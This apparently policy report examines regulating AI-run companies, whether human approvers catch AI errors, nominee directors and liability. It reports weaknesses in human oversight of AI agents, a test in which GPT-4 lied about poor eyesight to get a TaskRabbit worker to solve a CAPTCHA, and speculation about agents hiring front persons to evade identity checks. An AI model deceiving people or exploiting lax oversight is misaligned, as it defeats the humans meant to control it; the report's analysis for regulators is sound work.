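**Revocation** is simpler for an airline, whose planes stay on the ground, than for an AI-run company, which may hold customers' money and have hundreds of contracts to perform, with no employees to finish the work. The AI-run company would need a plan for closing down and a person outside the company who could take over its accounts. SIMOSO's insolvency rules address part of this problem by requiring that the digital wallets and keys needed to wind up a company be available.

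Every AI-run company above some small size should have to register, but only those whose failure would seriously harm outsiders should need a license. Governments license airlines and banks, whoever does the work, because their failures can kill people or wipe out savings. Similar requirements would be excessive for an automated flower shop. SIMOSO begins to make this distinction by allowing officials to demand capital, a guarantee or insurance from firms in finance, health care, construction and the custody of other people's assets.

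### Who would have to register?

Both Argentine definitions depend on a company needing no human workers for its everyday business. A company could probably fall outside them by giving one person a routine task that the AI depends on, such as opening the mail. It would gain little under the government's bill, because declaring itself automated adds almost no burden, but under SIMOSO it could avoid the required compliance officer, insurance and records.

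Sales per employee would be harder to manipulate, but many firms with large sales and few staff have nothing to do with AI. A company that owns one office tower may collect $20 million a year in rent with two employees.

A better trigger for registration might be what the AI is allowed to do. A company could have to register once its AI systems can commit it to more than, say, $1 million a month without a human's approval. Because the rule counts the monthly total, a company could not avoid it by splitting a large order into small ones. Officials could check the permissions on the company's bank accounts and ordering systems. The rule would also cover trading firms whose computers have bought and sold shares for decades, so lawmakers would have to exempt businesses that another regulator already supervises.

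A company could stay below the limit by paying someone to approve every order, so the law could count an approval only if the person had time to read the order. If one employee approved 2,000 orders in an eight-hour day, each approval would take about 14 seconds on average, and the regulator could treat those orders as automatic.

### Finding companies that do not declare themselves

Regulators often learn of wrongdoing from employees. If a company has none, officials would have to rely on other sources. Tax offices know a company's sales and payroll, and AI suppliers know which customers run thousands of agents around the clock. Banks have to find out who controls an account, and the company's customers and suppliers may notice that they never reach a person.

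None of these signs is conclusive. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 companies are automated and have not declared it. A search of tax records flags 80% of them, but also 5% of the other 99,000. It would flag 800 automated companies and 4,950 ordinary ones, so only about 14% of the flags would be correct, and inspectors would still have to visit the flagged companies.

Even so, the list would help a great deal. SIMOSO lets officials audit up to 5% of the companies in its simplified registration system each year, which would be 5,000 audits if all 100,000 companies were in that system. Officials would find about 50 of the 1,000 automated companies if they chose at random and nearly 700 if they chose from the list, provided that inspectors could recognize an automated company once they were inside. They could already do some of this targeting, because SIMOSO allows them to give priority to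 sectors with higher risk.

The chance of detection determines how large a penalty has to be. If registering costs a company $50,000 a year, a fine deters it from skipping registration only if the fine times the chance of being caught exceeds $50,000. At a 5% chance, the fine must exceed $1 million, which a small company could not pay. At 70%, about $72,000 is enough. Article 14 of the government's draft sets no penalty for failing to declare. A legislature could extend SIMOSO's rule on vacancies and make owners personally liable for debts that arise while an automated company is undeclared. Creditors would then do some of the searching for undeclared companies. A company run from abroad would be harder to find and punish, but local banks and customers could refuse to deal with it unless it registered.

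## Do human approvers catch the errors of AI systems?

A register or license can ensure that a human approves an AI-run company's important decisions, but not that this person notices the bad ones. In experiments, people who review an AI system's work miss many of its errors, especially those that look like good work. They do better when they have their own evidence, enough skill and enough time.

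### The hiring experiment

The 90% figure from Wilson and Caliskan comes from a hiring simulation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from usher to nurse practitioner. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, so they could choose how biased to make them.

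Without advice, participants favored white and non-white candidates about equally often. For high-status jobs, they favored white candidates in about 90% of choices when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and non-white candidates in about 91% when it recommended only non-white candidates. For low-status jobs, the figures were around 85%. Participants who rated the advice as poor often followed it anyway, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

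The candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the advice to break a tie did not misjudge any of them. The harm appears only over many choices, and each participant made four. The participants also had nothing at stake, and some paid so little attention that they picked the unqualified candidate, which led the researchers to exclude 15% of the trials. The result still matters for real hiring because 80% of organizations that use AI hiring tools said in a survey that they do not reject applicants without human review (cited in University of Washington, 2025).

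### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments comparing people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

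Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for nearly all the searching, reading and calculating. In the October 2026 run, which covers 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI still did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

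The 0.53 is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool, and the 0.35 for a legislature deciding whether to require human approval of a system that already works well alone. In the second case, the human may make the results worse. The 0.35 is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI by itself, and results varied widely between experiments. The experiments also covered many kinds of teamwork besides approval. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work between them, which is weak evidence against having a person recheck everything. Vaccaro and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

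### Supervising AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an error that made an automatic check fail. In the other two the code had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

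Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly because participants had practiced.

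People seem to do even worse when they approve an agent's actions one at a time. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding tool. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Software that judges each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

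The testers caught almost nothing that the software missed. They blocked only 6 commands that it let through, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% with the software alone to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify letting the software replace human approval by default, which it began doing for many customers in August 2026. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so a developer with a live customer database might read more carefully than they did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those where the software decided. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose the two modes for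 different kinds of work.

Many users do not review anything. Users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports earlier Anthropic research which found that new users let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. A law could stop companies from switching approvals off, but the same people would then have to click through requests they had preferred not to see.

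### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied certain claims. A computer program compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that were not on an approved list. The program was not modern AI, but human approval of its output raised the same problem. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims through this system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

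At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 150 full-time doctors for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna disputes this account. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before signing. The judge dismissed the patients' main claim but let two others proceed, one of them under California's unfair competition law. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they were still taking testimony in August 2026 and had not yet argued over whether the case could cover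 all affected patients.

Even if the figure is right, it does not show that the denials were wrong. The former executive who developed the system said it identified only claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But a doctor who has not opened the file cannot find the exceptions. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test, which had found the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal few such mistakes.

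### Why approvers miss errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains that people with automation bias may accept a machine's bad advice, and may also fail to act because it gave no warning. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the machine's output reliably cure the bias.

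Approvers who distrust the machine can also miss its errors if they lack time. A doctor with 60,000 claims to clear in a month could not have read the files, and neither could an officer with twenty seconds for each name on Lavender's list.

Reviewers may also lose the skill the job requires. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who search the bowel for growths with a camera. After 12 weeks of working with AI, their detection rate without it was 21% lower than before. The study compared two periods, so something else may also have changed between them. Park and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that people would keep most of their skill if they did 20% of tasks without AI. But they fitted the rate of forgetting in each profession to a single result, so the 20% figure is little more than a guess.

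People also have less reason to acquire the skill in the first place. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a theoretical model to show how this could harm everyone. In the model, accurate AI advice about a person's own situation makes studying less worthwhile. But people who study also add to the general knowledge that others rely on, and that knowledge shrinks when they stop.

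Attention fades when errors are rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". In the company's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Similarly, participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly, and a better AI system produces fewer visible failures.

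Finally, the output may not contain what a reviewer needs to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens. A sales forecast can look right even though the agent that wrote it used last year's prices. Asking the system to explain itself may not help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Both findings can be true if explanations make good advice easier to follow and bad advice more convincing.

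### Does a human approver make a bad system look safe?

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that such rules can do harm. If people cannot catch an algorithm's errors, a rule that puts a person in charge of it makes it easier to defend without making it safer, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. The front-line employee may take the blame for a system that senior officials chose.

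One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and said the score must not determine the sentence. Green replies that a warning does not make a bad score accurate, and that a score is useless if it is not allowed to affect the sentence. When judges overrule such tools, they often do so to jail people the tool would have released, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

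Green would not leave decisions to algorithms alone. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human check works, and then to win public approval. Legislatures could ask the same of an AI-staffed company, or at least ask it for evidence that its human checks work.

The best evidence that review can work comes from a case Green mentions briefly. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program estimates the risk to a child when someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they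 could check the score against other information. The county had introduced the program only in 2016, so they had also had little time to lose their skill at assessing calls themselves.

The Allegheny evidence comes from one office and one program, and the staff did not catch every error. But they were doing real work with serious consequences, whereas studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes. Participants in such experiments often have no source of information besides the screen, so the results may understate what a professional could do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents performed better with a person steering them than alone, although today's agents are stronger and need less help. Green is right that requiring human review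 does not prove that it works, but the Allegheny evidence shows that he is too pessimistic about it.

### What a reviewer needs

The Allegheny staff had independent evidence, which is probably the most important condition for catching errors. Without it, a reviewer could not have discovered that the warehouse worker's scanner was broken. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that reviewers also need competence, and it has to be competence at the task itself, because experience of using agents did not help. Finally, reviewers need time to examine the evidence and apply their skill.

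None of this helps if refusing can get reviewers fired, or even if it just makes more work for them. If a reviewer can approve with one click but must fill in a form to refuse, a tired reviewer will approve the doubtful cases. Cigna's scorecards counted how many cases each doctor cleared, so a doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow. A firm could require a short reason for both approvals and refusals, and ignore speed when deciding reviewers' pay and promotion.

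### How to test whether review works

The easiest thing to measure is the override rate, the share of the AI system's decisions that people reject or change. It equals

ec + (1 − e)f,

where e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of good decisions that they reject by mistake. Very different values can produce the same rate, as this example with 10,000 decisions and no mistaken rejections shows.

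| | Good system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 900 |

The rate at which people overrule an AI therefore doesn't show by itself whether they catch its errors. This applies to low rates, such as those of loan officers who follow SCHUFA's scores or users who approve 97% of a coding agent's requests, and to high ones, since the judges who overruled risk scores often made things worse. According to Green, some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. A firm could meet that standard by having its reviewers reject some of the machine's good decisions.

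Minutes per case are nearly as easy to record. A very short time can show that no review happened, since nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file, because a reviewer who knows that the software is timing her can leave the page open and do something else.

Planted errors are a better test because the firm knows the right answer. It mixes false cases in with real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The test should also count the good decisions that reviewers reject, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measures both kinds of error in an experiment with 11 actions that the task required and 7 that went beyond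 it.

Planted errors also make the override rate useful for estimating how many real errors get through. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of the planted errors and correctly overrule 1% of the real decisions. If the real errors are about as hard to spot, roughly 5% of the real decisions were wrong (0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05), and 4% got through. The estimate is rough because the catch rate is uncertain. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed defects that failed the automatic check, so a firm that planted only that kind would overrate its reviewers.

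The planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, provided the errors are frequent enough and the firm tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The firm has to prevent any planted decision from taking effect, and should keep the AI system from learning which cases are planted.

### When the AI is better than its approver

Suppose an AI system gets 95% of yes-or-no decisions right, its approver would get 80% right, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions, they would disagree 230 times. If the approver overruled the AI each time, she would correct 40 errors and introduce 190 new ones. On accuracy alone, she should usually defer to the AI unless she has information it lacks.

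A human approver may still know better than the AI what the decision is meant to achieve. A hospital's scheduling system might correctly predict that double-booking patients who often miss appointments will shorten the average wait. Many of those patients may be poor people who can't easily leave work, and they would wait longest when everyone turned up. Whether the hospital should accept that depends on its aims, which a more accurate forecast would not settle. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that, besides fixing errors, a person can add preferences and context that the agent lacks.

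Anthropic's users seem to review aims more actively than actions. They reject only 3% of the agent's requests to take a particular action but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those plans presumably had technical faults, but a user can often see that a plan is not what she wanted without knowing whether each command in it is safe. Approving plans also takes less time than approving every step. People could therefore approve the plan and leave software to check the commands, a division of labor of the kind Vaccaro and colleagues found promising.

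But an AI system can also influence what people aim for. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to the risk of reoffending after they saw a risk score, often without realizing it. In the hiring experiment, the candidates were equally qualified, so choosing among them was largely a question of fairness, and people still followed the AI. Approvers would be harder to sway if they wrote down their aims before they saw a recommendation and checked the results in bulk afterwards. A manager who saw a month's shortlists together could notice that nearly everyone on them was white, which she could not learn from reviewing five résumés in four minutes.

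## How do people come to hold office or sign documents without deciding anything?

Participants in the oversight experiments were supposed to look for errors, but a nominee director, who acts on someone else's instructions, is often paid not to. A nominee would satisfy a law requiring every company to have a human director, whether the instructions came from a hidden owner or from software. The trade in nominees is decades old, so there is good evidence about how it works and how it has survived attempts to stop it.

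### Three pieces of paper

A nominee arrangement usually depends on three documents, according to *How the nominee trick works*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. In the first, the nominee promises to do only what the real owner says. One declaration from 2010 reads, "I shall only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners."

The second is a general power of attorney, which lets the owner open bank accounts, sign contracts and collect debts for the company without instructing the nominee. The third is a resignation letter that the nominee has signed but not dated. If the company gets into trouble, someone can fill in a date and claim that the nominee had already left. The letter also makes it easy to remove a nominee who starts asking questions.

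The public register shows the nominee's name but none of these papers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the nominee has formal authority but almost no chance of being informed about the decisions (an E close to zero). Some providers advertise this ignorance. ICIJ found that a firm in Panama promised its nominees would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation".

Nominees are legal in many countries and have some ordinary uses. A firm that sells ready-made companies may need someone on the board until the buyer appoints real directors. The lawyer for one professional nominee insisted that his client was a genuine director because the client could refuse to sign documents, change the instructions to the bank and resign. But a person can have all those rights and still know nothing about the company.

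### Thousands of boards

Sark, a small island in the English Channel, had 575 residents in the late 1990s. *Review of Financial Regulation in the Crown Dependencies* (Edwards, 1998), commissioned by the British government, gives a rough count of 15,000 directorships held by residents. Three residents held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Most of the companies were registered in the Isle of Man, and the rest mainly in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Panama. A couple of nominees cost about £100 a year, and because Sark had no company tax or company law, an owner elsewhere could claim that the company was run from Sark and keep its affairs secret.

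Philip Croshaw had taken on 3,378 company directorships by January 1999, at £50 to £400 each, according to *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999). In a 2,000-hour working year, he could have given each company about 36 minutes. In January 1999 a Manchester court banned him from directing British companies, after one of his, a car hire firm, had collapsed with debts of £570,000. A Guernsey court also banned him that June.

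The first ruling reduced the trade on Sark, where one director told Piggott that fewer than 100 people were still in the business. The British government called the ruling a "fatal blow" to the trade, but many of the nominees moved to places such as Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius and Nevis, as ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* reports. Eight people linked to one former Sark resident's firm held directorships in 3,613 British companies and 1,830 in the British Virgin Islands. The South China Morning Post's *Revealed* reports that in 2012 journalists found 28 nominees fronting more than 21,500 companies.

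The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, showed that one of the firm's employees had sat on the boards of 10,969 companies over several decades and earned $900 a month, according to the Miami Herald's *Did this Panama Papers housekeeper really direct a North Korean arms deal?*. The firm kept signed resignation letters on file for its nominees.

The same article describes what can happen when such a company breaks the law. In December 2009, Thai security forces seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of weapons from North Korea. A New Zealand company had leased the plane, and its only visible director was a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. She pleaded guilty to making false statements on registration forms and received no penalty. Nobody has publicly identified the person who arranged the shipment.

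### How a residence rule created a market in Singapore

Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there, so that the authorities can reach someone responsible for the company. A foreign owner may not know anyone in the country, so local firms supply a resident as a nominee director for a fee. In the Parliament of Singapore's *Corporate Service Providers Bill* (2024) debate, a member quoted a newspaper report that one nominee held 980 directorships. A requirement for a locally resident compliance officer, like the one in Argentina's SIMOSO bill, could easily create a similar market.

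In 2023 Singapore's police uncovered a money-laundering case involving about S$3 billion and ten foreign-born suspects. The Edge Singapore reported that many of them had set up companies with local citizens as directors. Parliament passed new rules in July 2024, though the minister said work on them had begun before the case.

*Corporate Service Providers Act 2024*, from Singapore's company regulator, ACRA, attributes most of the misuse to providers that had arranged for unqualified people to serve as nominees. Under the resulting law, in force since June 2025, anyone who works as a nominee for a living must generally be appointed through a registered provider, and the provider must first judge the person fit and proper. A provider that breaks this rule can be fined up to S$100,000. A companion law makes nominee status public and requires companies to tell the regulator whom each nominee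 represents.

These changes are sensible, but the provider that judges a nominee's fitness also earns money by placing that nominee. The test covers capacity as well as honesty, so a provider should ask whether someone with 500 companies has time for another, but it has little reason to ask unless the regulator checks. Between 2021 and June 2024, the regulator imposed 41 penalties on providers and their qualified staff, 31 of which suspended or cancelled a registration, in an industry of nearly 3,000 registered providers.

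### What providers did when nobody seemed to be watching

Under international standards, authorities must be able to find a company's real owner, which in practice requires the provider selling the company to collect proof of identity. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer could buy a company without revealing who was behind it. They sent about 7,400 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Some emails appeared to come from an ordinary customer, while others contained hints of corruption or terrorism.

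Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Most of the providers that did not reply also ignored a later, harmless question, so their silence was usually not a refusal. On average, a customer had to approach about eight providers in rich countries to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens.

Tax havens did best largely because rich countries had pressed them to regulate their providers, while the United States and others had left their own mostly unregulated. No provider in Jersey, for instance, offered to set up a company without asking for identification. Edwards had recommended licensing providers there and on the neighboring islands about a decade earlier. This is the best evidence that any of the remedies works, although it concerns identification, not whether directors pay attention.

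Telling providers about the international standard made no clear difference to their behavior. In the United States, however, a warning about the American tax authority reduced the share of emails that led to an offer without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. Providers seem to respond to an authority when they expect it to enforce the rules against them.

Findley repeated the experiment with other researchers in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of approaches led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% the first time. The two groups of providers differed, so this doesn't establish that compliance got worse, but it is hard to see any improvement. The paper also found that differences in the strictness of each place's laws in 2010 accounted for only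 about 17% of the variation in how well providers complied in the first experiment.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

People can also sign without deciding when nobody is hiding anything. In many American states, a lender needs a court's approval to take a home whose owner has stopped paying the mortgage. After the 2008 financial crisis, lenders had an enormous number of these foreclosure cases, which they supported with affidavits in which an employee swore that they had personal knowledge of the debt.

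Jeffrey Stephan signed such documents for the lender GMAC. ProPublica reports that he testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 a month, and possibly 10,000. Neither he nor his team checked that the information was accurate, and he did not sign in front of a notary, although the law required it. If he signed 10,000 a month and worked eight hours a day, he had about a minute for each. A Chase employee testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

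Her answer would be even weaker in an AI-staffed organization. At Chase, a clerk may have opened the borrower's file and been able to answer questions about it under oath. If AI agents had prepared the affidavit, the signer could at best swear that the system was usually right.

Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer in Maine, exposed the practice after he noticed Stephan's name on several documents in one homeowner's case and questioned him under oath, according to the ABA Journal. In a Florida case in December 2009, cited by Liddell and Liddell, Stephan had already admitted to signing about 10,000 documents a month. Any court or regulator could have acted on that sworn admission in the months before Cox questioned him. Cox succeeded because he had a client whose home was at risk and the legal right to question the person who signed. People affected by an AI system's decisions could be given the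 same right to question the human who approved them.

GMAC paused evictions in 23 states. It also trained its signers, wrote a stricter policy and "substantially increased" the number of people signing, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. More signers help if each uses the extra time to read. But ProPublica later found the company was still relying on documents Stephan had signed.

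In February 2012, five large mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, reached a settlement with the federal government and 49 states that officials valued at $25 billion. Ten companies agreed to another, worth $8.5 billion, in January 2013. Much of the total was relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts, and the settlements also covered other abuses, so the false affidavits cost less than these sums. To address the cause, the 2012 agreement required signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to and banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste. Cigna's monthly scorecards, which showed how fast each doctor cleared claims, would be hard to reconcile with such a rule.

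### Which remedies have worked?

**Identity checks and registers of owners** can reveal who is behind a company only if someone verifies the entries. Britain's public register of owners long required no proof, and one entry listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven". New British directors and controllers have had to prove their identity since November 2025. This should stop people from inventing directors, but most nominees are real people who could pass the check. Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets* describes an agency that set up hundreds of British firms using 32 nominees, including its office administrator and its cleaner.

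The intermediaries often don't know the owners either. Two months after Mossack Fonseca discovered the leak, it still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, according to Re:Baltica's *Inside the fall of Mossack Fonseca*. In 2011, when an investigator there asked who owned one company, the firm named a nominee who had once worked as a housekeeper.

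**Caps on directorships** are easy to enforce where a register lists every post. Singapore's government considered a cap but decided that it would be a "blunt tool", since some people can handle many companies, honest firms would pay more for directors, and criminals would find ways around it. Edwards also preferred a general duty not to take on too many directorships. Still, a cap makes evasion harder, because it takes more people. Under India's general limit of 20 companies per director, Sark's 15,000 directorships would have needed at least 750 people, more than lived on the island. But a cap does not make directors attentive, and a doctor who owns a single "friendly" professional corporation may still have no say in running it.

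Disqualification removes a nominee only from companies in places where the order applies. According to Piggott, Croshaw may have kept his posts at more than 2,000 companies in Dublin and the Isle of Man after the Manchester ruling. Disqualification works better when other authorities follow, though the owner can still hire somebody else. The Isle of Man followed a British ruling on another nominee, who lost his posts at 1,810 companies there.

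**Shadow-director rules** instead treat the owner with real authority as though they held the office. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a person is a shadow director if the directors are "accustomed to act" on that person's instructions, and a shadow director can owe the company the same general duties as its directors. A claimant first has to find that person, which nobody managed to do in the case of the arms plane. The act also says that a parent company does not owe a subsidiary these duties just because the subsidiary's board follows its instructions, so the duties might not apply to a holding company that owns an AI-run business.

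Edwards's proposed code of conduct would have required directors to know who owned the company, what it did and what its finances were, and would have barred them from assigning their responsibilities to others. A regulator could test a director's knowledge in an interview. Someone who was a director of 3,378 companies would fail, and so would a human director who could not explain what a company's AI system had bought that month.

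### When the hidden controller is software

An AI-run company could openly achieve the same effect as all three documents. Access to the bank account would replace the power of attorney, and an employment contract could require the director to approve whatever the system recommended. The owner could dismiss a director who refused, so nobody would need an undated resignation letter.

The software would also leave better evidence than a hidden owner does. If its logs showed that a director had approved all 4,000 of its recommendations, most of them within seconds, a court could easily conclude that the director was accustomed to following them. But as under India's similar rule, the software itself could not be liable. Disqualifying it would also achieve little, because the owner could switch to another model the same day.

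Liability therefore has to fall on the owner or on the front person. It should usually fall on the owner, who chose the system, takes the profit and can change how the company works. A front person who earns $900 a month cannot compensate anyone for a serious loss. Bar and Bench notes that India's securities regulator has a related rule, which makes the firms it regulates "solely responsible" for the output of any AI tool they use, even one they bought. That stops a firm from blaming its supplier, but it doesn't help victims if the firm has no money.

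Punishing front persons could still discourage people from taking such posts. A campaigner at Global Witness, which investigates corruption, told the Miami Herald that prosecutions would make the work "less attractive". The Sark ruling seems to have had that effect locally. In a company with no members, such as the one Bayern described, the front person might also be the only human a court could find.

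AI agents may eventually hire their own front persons. In a test OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, after sending a message that claimed poor eyesight. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Running an errand is very different from directing a company, but an agent with an email account and some money could approach the same providers that Findley and colleagues contacted under the names of 21 invented consultants.

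Shopping around would also be easier for software than for a person. In the tax havens, only about 4% of approaches led to an offer without identification, which might discourage someone who has to write each email and wait for replies. If providers decide independently, an agent that sent 100 emails would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one such offer.

Strict duties on providers would be a better defense than relying on dishonest providers being inconvenient to find. Singapore's rule that companies must tell the regulator whom each nominee acts for was meant for human owners, but it could also work when an AI agent is behind the nominee. If an agent tried to hire a nominee for itself, the company would have no person to name, and an honest provider would have to refuse.

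## Does making a person answerable give that person control?

A front person who could be ruined by a bad decision might start to read what she signs. Many proposals for human officers assume that if the law names a human and makes her liable, fear of liability will make her take charge. Critics expect her to take the blame while the AI system goes on deciding. Accidents with older kinds of automation support the critics, but two laws on executives suggest that liability can sometimes change what people know and do.

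### Blamed for the machine

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators could not see this because a light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and they had to infer the water level from an indirect reading. That reading suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps and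 made the accident far worse. A presidential commission found deep problems in how the plant was run, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and headlines blamed human error.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, and the crew had about four minutes to do it. But once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back, so lowering it seemed to be a mistake. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive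 control", a phrase from the French investigation.

American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A law on AI-staffed companies could repeat this mistake if it let an AI system comply by showing each decision to a human before it takes effect, because every bad decision would then become the human's fault.

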